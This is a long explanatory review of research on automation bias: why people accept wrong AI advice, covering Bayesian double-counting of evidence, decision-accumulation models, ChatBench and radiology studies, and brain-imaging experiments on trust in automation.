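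The two measures can give different results. Suppose the true values for two images are 40% and 30%, an expert working alone would estimate both correctly, and the AI's predictions are 20 points too low. If the expert gives the AI a weight of 0.45, both estimates fall by 9 points, to 31% and 21%. The AI shifts both estimates equally, but only the second crosses the cut-off and counts as automation bias.

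| | All aided estimates | No time limit | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement replaced by the AI's wrong one | 38 of 560 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in those cases | 23.6 points | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The experts gave the AI almost as much weight as their own earlier estimates. The 7% figure would be higher if it covered only the cases in which the AI was wrong, but the 560 cases also include all those in which it was right. The AI also led experts to correct a wrong judgement in 29 cases, and their average error fell.

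Time pressure did not make the reversals more common. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that it made them more severe, but they had only 19 cases in each condition, with widely varying errors, so the 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. By contrast, the shift in weights was calculated from all 560 estimates. Experts also relied more on the AI under time pressure in a separate comparison of how far each of them moved towards its advice.

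The weights are hard to interpret because no group repeated the task without the AI. An expert who looks at the same tissue twice will often give two different figures, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway. The AI's prediction and the expert's first estimate are also both imperfect guides to the true value. A second estimate that ignored the AI would therefore tend to resemble both, and the AI would get some weight in the statistical model despite having had no influence. Time pressure made the unaided estimates less accurate, which could inflate the AI's apparent weight further.

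The same problem affects a more encouraging result. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts may have recognised many of the poor predictions. But if they had ignored the AI and examined the tissue again, their second estimates would also tend to be nearer whichever figure was closer to the truth.

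Even an accurate measure of how much weight people give to advice would not prove that they are biased. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards advice is generally rational when the adviser is well-intentioned and independent. Human advice may also sway people this way, a question that an X-ray experiment comparing AI with human advisers addresses more directly.

A weighted average describes only the final estimate, so it can't show whether the person started from the AI's number, as the word "anchoring" suggests. An expert who started from the AI's 20% and adjusted upward too little could reach the same figure as one who started from the tissue and counted doubtful cells differently because of the AI.

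### Whether the model describes a real process

A model can fit the data closely without describing what happens in the brain. Accumulation models differ in their assumptions about noise and about whether support for one answer counts against the other. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that changes to a task seldom affect only one parameter, and that a change in one parameter can partly make up for a change in another.

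Modellers can guard against this in two ways. They can generate artificial data from known parameter values and check that the fitting procedure recovers those values, and they can compare rival models on the same data. In the aircraft experiment, the head-start model was one of the rivals and did worse in the comparison. Comparing models is more informative than a good fit alone, but it rules out only the rivals that someone has tried.

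Another possible explanation is that participants took a second look. A participant might reach an answer, notice that the label disagrees, and check the aircraft again before pressing the key. This would also make correct answers slower when the advice was wrong, and would lead some participants to switch to a wrong answer. Strickland and colleagues' model allowed each participant only one non-decision time, so it could not represent this extra step separately. The model reproduced the fast, middling and slow answers well without it, but inhibition is still an interpretation of the slower correct answers observed in the data.

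Evidence from decisions made without a machine makes this interpretation more plausible. *Humans strategically shift decision bias by flexibly adjusting sensory evidence accumulation* describes an experiment in which people tried to detect a target under conditions that encouraged them to report it freely or sparingly. They changed their bias as intended, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they accumulated sensory evidence. Strickland and colleagues also point to the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink in a printed word. A mismatched word, such as "red" in green ink, slows people down much more than a matching word speeds them up, which resembles the large inhibition and small excitation in the aircraft task.

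Advice could change the accumulation rate without changing how things look. In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, people judged the lengths of lines. Making one answer more common or more rewarding biased their choices but did not change how the lines looked to them. A participant in the aircraft task may likewise have seen the distances accurately but given them less weight. Researchers cannot tell from response times where in the brain this happens, which is one reason they have also recorded brain activity while people receive advice.

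### Slowing people down and showing advice late

The two routes to a mistake imply different remedies. If advice gives an answer a head start, slowing people down should help, because the evidence has more time to overcome it. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) takes this view, arguing that effortless AI output shifts the starting point so far that people need very little evidence to decide. It proposes interfaces that confront users with contradictions to bring the starting point back to neutral. Participants in the pathology study gave the AI more weight under time pressure, which fits this view, as far as those weights can be trusted.

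If advice changes how fast evidence accumulates, as the aircraft experiments suggest, slowing people down should help less. More time can remove some chance errors if evidence for the right answer still accumulates faster, but it only confirms the mistake if wrong advice has put the wrong answer's rate above the right one's. Participants in the aircraft task still got 73% of the wrong-advice cases right, so evidence for the right answer usually accumulated faster, and some extra caution might have helped. They answered in two to two and a half seconds on average, out of the eight they were allowed.

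Showing the advice late should work better if the advice changes the rates at which support builds up than if it adds a fixed amount of support. In the invented example, suppose the wrong advice arrives after 0.3 seconds, when the right answer has built up 0.60 of support and the wrong answer 0.45. The right answer's rate then drops to 1.3, but it still reaches the threshold at 0.61 seconds, before the wrong answer at 0.67. Any delay longer than about 0.19 seconds prevents the mistake. If the advice instead adds a fixed 0.3 to the wrong answer when it appears, the wrong answer still reaches the threshold first, at 0.47 seconds, despite the same 0.3-second delay.

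Showing the advice only after the worker has entered an answer would protect that first answer from either effect, which is one argument for the delayed advice that some interface designers have tested. Wrong advice can still influence the second decision if the worker reconsiders. Delay also has a drawback when the advice is right, because it leaves less time for the advice to prevent a wrong answer.

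## The explanation that workers misjudge how much the advice tells them

A worker can accept a wrong recommendation without using poor judgment. If an AI is usually right, following it is good policy, even though doing so will sometimes lead to an error. On this view, "bias" is the wrong word for many of the errors that researchers count in the experiments, just as it would be wrong to call a driver biased for following a usually reliable satnav to a closed road.

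According to the third explanation, workers are right to let advice influence them but misjudge how much it should. They may read everything on the screen and still treat a recommendation as stronger evidence than it is, or as new evidence when it repeats what they have already seen.

### When following wrong advice is good policy

In the worked example of 1,000 cases, the AI and the unaided worker would disagree on 260, and the AI would be right in 180 of them. Someone who knew only the two answers should side with the AI every time. This would raise correct decisions from 800 to 900 but also replace 80 of the worker's correct answers with wrong ones.

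A worker who overruled the AI only when her own evidence was very strong could make even more correct decisions, up to the 918 calculated earlier. But even with this best policy, she would lose 48 correct answers in cases where the AI is wrong, more than the 40 lost by the less skilled worker in the example.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) acknowledge in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that when advice is good, a decline in independent judgement is hard to distinguish from an efficient division of labour.

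Despite this objection, some errors do show that a worker used the advice poorly. The worker in the example rejected 45 right recommendations, when the best policy would have rejected about 14. However, the number of wrong recommendations she accepted isn't evidence that she used the advice poorly.

### Bayes' rule for advice

Bayes' rule describes the best use of advice. Suppose a technician has to decide whether a pump is faulty, and an AI gives its own opinion. In odds form, the rule is

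odds of a fault = prior odds × R(own evidence) × R(advice)

The prior odds reflect how common faults are in such pumps. R(own evidence) is how many times more likely the technician's evidence would be if the pump were faulty than if it were sound. R(advice) is the same ratio for the AI's opinion, calculated only among pumps that look the same to her as this one. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a probability of 75%.

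She could get any of these terms wrong. Suppose the AI flags 90% of faulty pumps and 10% of sound ones, so that a flag multiplies the odds by 9. If half of all pumps are faulty, a flagged pump is 90% likely to be faulty. If only 1 in 100 is faulty, then out of 1,000 pumps the AI will flag 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so a flagged pump is only about 8% likely to be faulty. A technician who takes "90% accurate" to mean "90% likely to be faulty" will order many needless repairs. Baggage and cancer screening carry the same risk, because most bags are harmless and most scans show no cancer.

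Knowing an AI's overall accuracy also does little to help workers tell which of its recommendations to doubt. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made better decisions when the AI had greater metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that its confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Some interfaces don't display the AI's confidence, so people have to guess it. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes research by Colombatto and Fleming in which participants took a quick answer as a sign that a person or an AI was confident, even when it was not.

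### Counting the same evidence twice

A technician who knows exactly how reliable the AI is can still misjudge the chance of a fault by ignoring what evidence the AI used. Suppose a pump has even prior odds of a fault, its vibration favours a fault 3 to 1, and the AI's evidence favours a fault 4 to 1. If the AI's evidence is unrelated to the vibration, such as a chemical test of the oil, the two ratios multiply to 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of a fault.

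But suppose the AI read the same vibration data and added a temperature reading that favours a fault by only 4 to 3. Its odds of 4 to 1 already include the vibration evidence behind her 3 to 1, so the correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. If she still multiplies the two ratios, she counts the vibration twice and arrives at 92%, an error called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a physician fails to realise that an AI's recommendation already takes account of key test results.

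She would repair the pump at either 80% or 92%, so the double-counting has not yet changed that decision, but it does change whether she checks first. Suppose a needless repair wastes 100 minutes, and a test that settles the question takes 10. At 80%, the test saves an average of 20 minutes and is worth doing. At 92%, it seems to save only about 8, so she skips the test that would have shown her if the pump was sound. An observer would see her checking less, as workers do in the first explanation, but she doesn't overrate the AI and would have done the test if she had worked out the odds correctly.

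Double-counting can also reverse a correct decision when the worker knows more than the AI. Suppose the vibration alone favours a fault 4 to 1, but the maintenance log shows that a colleague has just changed the pump's mounting, which probably explains the vibration. Given both pieces of evidence, the technician's odds are 3 to 1 against a fault. The AI has only the vibration data and recommends a repair. Its recommendation adds no new evidence, so she should leave the pump alone. If she treats the AI's 4 to 1 odds as independent evidence, her odds become 4 to 3 in favour of a fault, and she orders the repair.

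| Who knows what | Technician's odds of a fault | AI's odds of a fault | Correct combined odds | Odds if she treats the two as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their evidence is separate | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 (92%) | 12 to 1 (92%) |
| The AI has all her evidence and more | 3 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 (80%) | 12 to 1 (92%) |
| She has all the AI's evidence and more | 1 to 3 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 3 (25%) | 4 to 3 (57%) |

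Shared evidence may also make an AI seem more reliable than it is. Many workers never learn whether a given recommendation was right. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung) explores the hypothesis that people without feedback judge an adviser by whether it agrees with opinions they hold confidently. Suppose a worker and an AI are each right on 80% of cases with two possible answers. They will agree on 68% of cases if their errors are independent, and on all of them if they make the same errors. A worker who judged by agreement would therefore trust the AI most when it made the same errors as the worker, even though its advice would then add no information.

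### When a better AI makes the worker less accurate

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a general model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The worker and the AI each hold a set of cues, or small pieces of evidence, about a question with two possible answers. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Each side's capability τ measures how informative its cues are in total. The model also includes how aware the worker is of the overlap and how much weight β she gives the AI. A β of 1 is full weight, and Kong and colleagues call a lower β undertrust.

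Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. A worker who ignores the overlap completely therefore adds her own log-odds to β times the AI's and picks whichever answer the total favours. Her accuracy is then

Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

where H is the human, A is the AI, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. The term 2βλτ_A is the penalty for double-counting. A misleading cue that both sides hold pushes the worker the wrong way twice.

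A worker who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse, on average, with the AI's opinion than without it, since she could always give it no weight. But a weak AI makes a worker with correlation neglect less accurate than she would be alone whenever the overlap λ is greater than 1 − β/2. If she gives the AI full weight (β = 1), that means an overlap of more than half.

The formula gives the following results for a worker who is right 76.0% of the time when working alone, already has 90% of the AI's cues, and ignores this overlap.

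| AI's accuracy alone | Worker's accuracy with full weight on the AI | Worker's accuracy with half weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 75.4% | 75.9% |
| 65% | 75.1% | 75.8% |
| 74% | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| 77% | 76.9% | 76.7% |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 59% to 65%, the worker who gives it full weight becomes slightly less accurate. The better AI has more evidence, so its advice moves her further, but she already has nine-tenths of that evidence and ends up counting it twice. The AI has to improve further before the tenth that is new to her outweighs the harm from this double counting.

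Too little trust helps in the upper rows because giving the AI half weight also halves the influence of the double-counted evidence. The worker still misunderstands the overlap, but her two errors partly cancel. By the last row, the AI has enough information that underusing it does more harm than the reduced double counting does good. Kong and colleagues conclude that the best level of trust depends on the AI and the task, so an employer shouldn't automatically aim for full weight.

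These effects are small. The formula implies that double-counting with full weight lowers a worker's overall accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points compared with working alone. The loss can be larger if she gives the AI more than full weight. It can also be much larger on the cases where the AI is wrong, because gains on the other cases offset it in her overall accuracy. But correlation neglect alone is unlikely to explain a large fall in overall accuracy.

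### What the ChatBench data can test

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. After exclusions, the data contained 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

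The advice raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama alone at 78.7%. Kong and colleagues estimate that the workers gave the AI's advice only 28.5% of the weight they should have.

Kong and colleagues then simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, the rule followed GPT-4o about 92% of the time, while the real workers did so 70% of the time. The rule would have raised accuracy to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues think this is because the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not.

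The estimate of trust may be low partly because the workers saw only a single response to each question. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by having each model answer a question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. If the workers could not tell a question that GPT-4o always gets right from one that it gets right half the time, they could not give each response its proper weight, and the calculation would count this as undertrust.

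ChatBench is a weak test of double-counting because the estimated overlap was small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and only about 20% even in maths. With a weight of 0.285, the model predicts that a weak AI will do harm only when the overlap exceeds 86%. The data rule out workers who ignored the overlap entirely, but don't show how well the workers allowed for it.

### Radiologists who see the same X-ray as the AI

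The information a person and an AI have should overlap much more when both look at the same picture. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Contextual information that the AI did not have made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own reading.

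Moehring gave more detail in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. More than 225 radiologists took part, and the AI, trained on roughly 250,000 X-rays, did better alone than about three-quarters of them. The radiologists moved their assessments towards its predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient did not have the condition, but when it was uncertain they did worse than without it.

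An uncertain prediction can do harm when a worker mistakes it for independent evidence. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on an X-ray raises the probability to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and is also 30%. It gives the radiologist no new information, so she should stay at 30%. If she treats it as independent, she multiplies the odds by 3.9 again and wrongly concludes that the patient probably has pneumonia, with a probability of 62%. Even if she gave the prediction half weight, she would reach 46%, which is still too high.

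Moehring also described a study of fact-checkers who saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the estimate was close to certain, they did worse than the AI would have done alone, and they sometimes overruled it even at 95% certainty. The main cause was that they overestimated the value of their own information, whereas the radiologists judged theirs about correctly and undervalued the AI's. Moehring suggests that radiologists learn the worth of their own judgement from long practice.

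These results fit poorly with the third explanation of overreliance, because people who give advice too little weight should accept fewer wrong recommendations than people who weight it correctly. Suppose the prior odds are even, a radiologist's own evidence is 5 to 1 against a disease, and an AI using separate evidence wrongly puts the probability of disease at 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If she gives the AI full weight, her odds become 3.8 to 1 in favour of the disease, and she makes the wrong diagnosis. If she gives it half weight, the AI multiplies her odds by only about 4.4, the square root of 19, so they remain slightly against the disease and she makes the correct diagnosis.

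Double-counting has the opposite effect and can produce commission errors even in people who undervalue advice overall. The radiologist study is better evidence for this than ChatBench because it found both the reasoning error and a loss of accuracy in cases where the theory allows for one. But the finding that radiologists treated the two readings as independent comes from comparing their answers with a statistical ideal. They might also have done worse for another reason, such as being distracted by the AI's uncertain predictions.

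### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A worker who isn't sure can often pass the case to a colleague or ask for another test. Marcoccia and colleagues studied whether AI advice makes people less willing to hold back in this way. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

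In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a replication that used recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, when the advice appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it, so people don't have to seek out the advice for it to have this effect.

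The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined.

| | No AI, no stakes | AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

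Without AI, participants were well calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was close to the share of questions they got right. With AI, average confidence was several times the share they got right. When money was at stake, participants without AI lost about 1.3 cents per question on average, and those with AI lost about 6.4 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every question.

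The advice was usually wrong, but this does not rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for the result, contrary to what Marcoccia and colleagues argue. Whether it was sensible to rely on the AI depends on what participants could know, and they did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would fail. Someone who had found that AI answers such questions correctly three times in four would reasonably be about 75% sure of its answer. That expectation was plausible, because when the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were frequently right on the others. A drop in "I don't know" answers is also not a fault in itself, since people who gain information should decline to answer less often.

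The effect of money is harder to explain as sensible delegation. With 10 cents at stake, participants asked the AI about fewer questions (4.93 of the six instead of 5.44) and got more right, although the advice was the same. Such a small sum should have made little difference if they were already using everything they knew. Some apparently had doubts, or knew the answer, but acted on this only when an error cost them money. This fits the effort account better than the idea that they misjudged the AI.

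However, participants did not go back to saying "I don't know". In the third experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, those with AI still declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on declining, but it did not in any of the three experiments that tested this.

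Capraro told IBM, for *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain*, that the behaviour looked "more like outsourcing the judgment altogether" than taking a second opinion. Workers in ChatBench gave the AI too little weight, which seems to contradict this, but they had already committed to an answer. The film questions were so obscure that many people had no answer to defend, and by Bayes' rule someone with almost no evidence should adopt nearly any opinion she considers reliable. IBM notes that the paper has not been peer reviewed and did not establish why people became more willing to answer.

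People may also mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. In another experiment, analysts saw an AI agent's choices as their own. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat. In one of their two experiments, they randomly assigned 300 participants to receive AI advice or not, and the advice raised participants' confidence in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from the AI's plans. People who chose to take or rely on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed important information.

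### Advice that disagrees

Other researchers found that AI advice lowered confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. After a short conversation, each of 440 participants decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, and made a final prediction. The estimate did not come from an AI, and the researchers had deliberately set it above or below the participant's own prediction.

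Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Among participants whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice when it was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Bayes' rule may reconcile the two studies. Suppose a worker is 75% sure of an answer, which is odds of 3 to 1. If independent advice favours the same answer 2 to 1, she should become 86% sure. If it favours the other answer 2 to 1, she should keep hers but be only 60% sure. If it favours the other answer 4 to 1, she should switch and be 57% sure. Agreement therefore raises her confidence, while conflicting advice lowers it unless the advice is strong enough to make her surer of the new answer than she was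 of the old one. Soleimanof and Neufeld gave every participant conflicting advice, so the rule predicts a drop in confidence.

Nobody knows how often the advice in the film experiments conflicted with what participants thought, because Marcoccia and colleagues never asked for an answer before showing the advice. They treat the advice as conflicting, and find it striking that it raised confidence. But a participant with no idea what animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix* has no belief for the AI to contradict. Some participants must have abandoned an answer that would have been correct, since the group with AI gave fewer correct answers overall, but many others may have had no answer of their own and used the AI's.

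Agreement versus conflict is therefore a plausible explanation, but neither study tests it. The studies also differ in method and task. One compared people with and without AI, while the other compared the same people before and after advice. According to Salvador, the second had no group without advice, so confidence might have fallen merely because the researchers asked for a second prediction. A film detail has a fixed answer that an AI might well know, whereas people who have talked to a stranger may feel they can judge that person's generosity better than an AI can. A better test would record everyone's first answer and confidence, then randomly show them agreeing advice, conflicting advice or none.

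The errors that wrong advice causes depend on whether it agrees with the worker's own answer. When there are only two possible answers and the advice agrees with her, she was already wrong, so the advice did not cause her initial error, but it can still stop her from asking for a second opinion. When the advice conflicts with her answer, it can lead her to abandon a correct one, but it may also make her doubtful enough to recheck the evidence.

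### Telling workers what the AI has already seen

If double-counting causes errors, workers need to know what evidence a recommendation is based on. Once the technician learns that the AI used her own vibration data, she can correct her estimate from 92% to 80% and see that the test is worth doing. More time would help only if she used it to find this out. Otherwise she would multiply the same two ratios again.

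Moehring suggested training people to combine probabilities, which he called hard, and training AI systems to focus on what people overlook. Kong and colleagues make a proposal similar to the second. In their model, reducing the overlap between the AI's information and the worker's makes a worker who neglects that overlap more accurate, even if the AI gets no better. For example, a hospital might prefer a system that is good at finding the tumours its radiologists miss to one that scores higher overall by finding the tumours they already see.

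A more drastic remedy is to stop asking people to combine their own judgment with the AI's advice. In the 2023 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists' mistakes can be corrected, the best arrangement gives each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help. This removes the double-counting and the undertrust, but no one would review the cases the AI decides.

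## What brain measurements show about following advice

The three explanations differ on what happens in the few seconds before a worker answers. A baggage screener who clears a bag with a knife in it may not have looked at the knife, may have seen it but given it too little weight, or may have trusted the software over her own judgment. She presses the same button in each case. Krueger (2016), in *Neural Signatures of Trust during Human-Automation Interactions*, his final report on three brain-scanning studies for the US Air Force, similarly justifies the scans by arguing that the same behaviour can come from very different processes in the brain.

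### What fMRI and EEG measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes when brain cells in a region become more active. It can locate the change to within a few millimetres. But blood responds over several seconds, so fMRI blurs together the steps of a quick decision.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes to measure small voltages on the scalp. It can track changes from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where in the brain they begin. Researchers usually average recordings from many events of the same kind, such as a picture appearing, to find the brain's typical response, called an event-related potential.

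### What each explanation predicts

If wrong advice misleads people because they look less at the evidence, their brains should respond more weakly to that evidence when they accept the advice. The screener's visual areas should react less to a knife she misses than to one she finds. Her brain activity should also show little sign that she noticed a conflict between the bag's contents and the advice.

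If advice changes how people weigh the evidence, the brain's early response to the knife should be about normal. Support for the answer "knife" should then build up more slowly when the software has cleared the bag.

If people misjudge how much the advice tells them, brain measurements should show normal responses to both the knife and the advice, and a surprise response when highly rated advice turns out to be wrong. These predictions are the least distinctive, because someone who rates an AI correctly would also be surprised by a rare error. To look for double-counting in the brain, researchers would have to vary whether the AI's evidence repeated what the participant had already seen.

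### Searching for knives in a scanner

In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of 24 volunteers (average age 20) as they searched X-ray images of luggage for knives. Twelve received advice from a supposed human expert and twelve from a supposedly expert machine. In each trial, the participant read advice to search or clear the bag, saw the image for 4 seconds, accepted or rejected the advice, and then learned whether that choice was correct. Participants started with $40 and lost 30 cents for each mistake.

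The advice was right 60% of the time, and its only errors were recommendations to search bags that had no knife. Half of the bags contained a knife, but the adviser recommended searching 90% of all bags, so a recommendation to search was right only 56% of the time. In a separate study, ten people who did the task without advice performed better than either group in the scanner.

In the second half of the task, participants with the human adviser accepted less bad advice than those with the machine, but the evidence for this is weak. Goodyear and colleagues report a p value of 0.040, but their t value of 1.84 gives that figure only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in a single direction. They had planned two-tailed tests and had expected the difference to go the other way. A two-tailed test gives a p value of about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. However, a test of whether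 the two groups changed differently over time was significant.

The groups differed in brain activity before they differed in behaviour. When participants decided whether to follow bad advice in the first half, several regions were more active in the group with the human adviser. They included the precuneus and the temporoparietal junction, which other researchers have linked to thinking about people's traits and intentions, and the posterior insula, which they have linked to sensing the state of one's own body. The early difference in brain activity could have led to the later one in behaviour, but Goodyear and colleagues found no significant correlation between their estimates of how strongly these regions influenced one another and how often participants accepted advice.

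Comparing human and machine advisers cannot show why people accept wrong advice from either. A secondary analysis compared accepting advice with rejecting it and found differences in eight brain areas, but it combined right and wrong advice. Some of those areas control movement or process touch, so part of the difference may come from pressing different buttons to accept and reject.

Participants also took longer to respond to bad advice than to good advice, as in the aircraft experiment, where wrong advice seemed to slow the build-up of support for the right answer. A simpler explanation here is that participants were less confident about bags without a knife. All the bad advice concerned those bags, while most of the good advice concerned bags with a knife.

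### Advice that misses the knife

In a companion study, the adviser was again right 60% of the time, but its errors were failures to detect knives. A participant who accepted this bad advice made an omission error. In her doctoral thesis, *The Neural Basis of Advice Utilization During Human and Machine Agent Interactions*, Goodyear (2016) reports that people reduced their use of advice more when it came from the machine than when it came from a human, the opposite of what the false-alarm study found. The brain regions involved included some that process visual information, such as the lingual gyrus.

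Krueger's report attributes the behaviour partly to high expectations of the machine and partly to a shift in attention caused by the misses. Such a shift would fit the explanation that people look less or look differently. But if the misses made participants watch more closely, they also reduced reliance on the machine, so the study may be better evidence of how people recover from overreliance than of how they fall into it.

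The first of the three studies used reliable advice, right 90% of the time, which is closer to what most workers receive. According to Krueger, participants at first accepted the machine's advice more often than the human's, but this difference disappeared with experience. Brain regions that respond to rewards, including part of the striatum, were active as participants learned. Krueger calls the rate of acceptance "trust", but a person may accept advice for other reasons, such as being unable to find the knife.

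### Inferring a mental process from an active region

Goodyear and colleagues suggest that participants whose precuneus and insula were active were judging the adviser's character and drawing on their own bodily reactions. This infers mental processes from brain activity, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. The inference is weak when a region is also active during many other mental processes.

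By Bayes' rule, activity in a brain region is weaker evidence of a particular mental process when the region is also active in many other tasks. Suppose a region is active in 80% of tasks that involve judging someone's character and in 40% of other tasks. If the two kinds of task are equally common, finding the region active raises the probability that people were judging character from 50% to only 67%. If the region were active in just 10% of other tasks, the probability would rise to 89%.

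The luggage study's discussion section links the posterior cingulate cortex both to adapting one's behaviour and to reflecting on oneself. People could plausibly do either when advice turns out to be bad, and they could also be annoyed at losing 30 cents.

Reverse inference can still suggest an idea worth testing. If participants were judging the adviser's character, information about it should change both their brain activity and their decisions. EEG researchers face the same difficulty when they interpret a voltage over the front of the head as a sign of conflict or effort.

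### Watching a machine make mistakes

De Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018) studied whether the brain registers a machine's errors. In *Learning From the Slips of Others*, they recorded EEG as people watched algorithms report which way an arrow pointed, and analysed data from 19 of 21 participants. Two algorithms were right 90% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. The researchers told participants, as a cover story, that top programmers had written one algorithm in each pair and poor programmers had written the other.

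About 0.3 seconds after an algorithm gave its answer, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference was 6.1 microvolts for the more reliable algorithms and 2.4 for the less reliable ones. The response to errors was also larger when participants reported more trust in an algorithm. The cover stories had no detectable effect on this response.

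This result can be reconciled with the idea that trust makes people stop watching, because the attention model predicts little complacency under the experiment's conditions. Participants had no other task while they watched, the correct answer was obvious, and the researchers quizzed them regularly to keep their attention. The larger response may also have come from surprise rather than trust itself, because the reliable algorithms made errors less often.

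Participants in this experiment had no advice to follow. De Visser and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a larger response to an error would make someone less likely to comply with the algorithm later.

The brain also responds when a machine disagrees with a person's own choice. Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025), in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, asked 34 people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, then showed them what a supposed AI had chosen. Two brain responses were larger when the AI's choice contradicted the participant's, the earlier one beginning about 0.3 seconds after the AI's choice appeared. However, these participants had already made their choice, unlike workers who see the advice first.

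### Following a wrong marker from a drone

The virtual-reality experiment in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the explanations, because it compares brain activity when people followed wrong advice and when they resisted it. The analysis covered 17 people, who viewed the ground from a simulated drone. As each object came into view, a marker appeared over it, red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants knew that the AI made mistakes, and they had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves whether the object was a target. The scene was dark in half of the blocks.

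In the dark, participants were correct about 84% of the time on average, but only 43.5% of the time when the marker was wrong. Every object had a coloured marker, so there is no baseline for their accuracy without this help.

When the marker was wrong, electrodes towards the back of the head recorded different responses to targets and non-targets, even in trials where participants followed the AI. Baker and colleagues conclude that the brain had registered the object correctly and that automation bias acts at a later stage. If so, the advice probably misled these participants by changing how they weighed what they saw, rather than by stopping them from looking.

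But the colour of the marker could have produced the same difference. When the AI was wrong, every target had a blue marker and every non-target a red one, and anyone could see the colour without examining the object. A fairer test would compare objects with the same colour marker, such as targets the AI wrongly marked blue and non-targets it correctly marked blue.

A computer classifier provides some evidence against the colour explanation. Baker and colleagues used it to draw judgements from EEG recorded before people responded, and then simulated teams from the individual recordings. When the marker was wrong, a majority vote among eight people was right 42.6% of the time, while a team decision based on the classifier was right 68.3% of the time. A classifier that had learned only the colours should have done worse than chance on these trials if the researchers trained it on all the trials,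 because the AI was right in most of them. However, the paper is inconsistent about which signals the classifier used. One passage names frontal signs of mental effort, while a table lists mostly electrodes further back.

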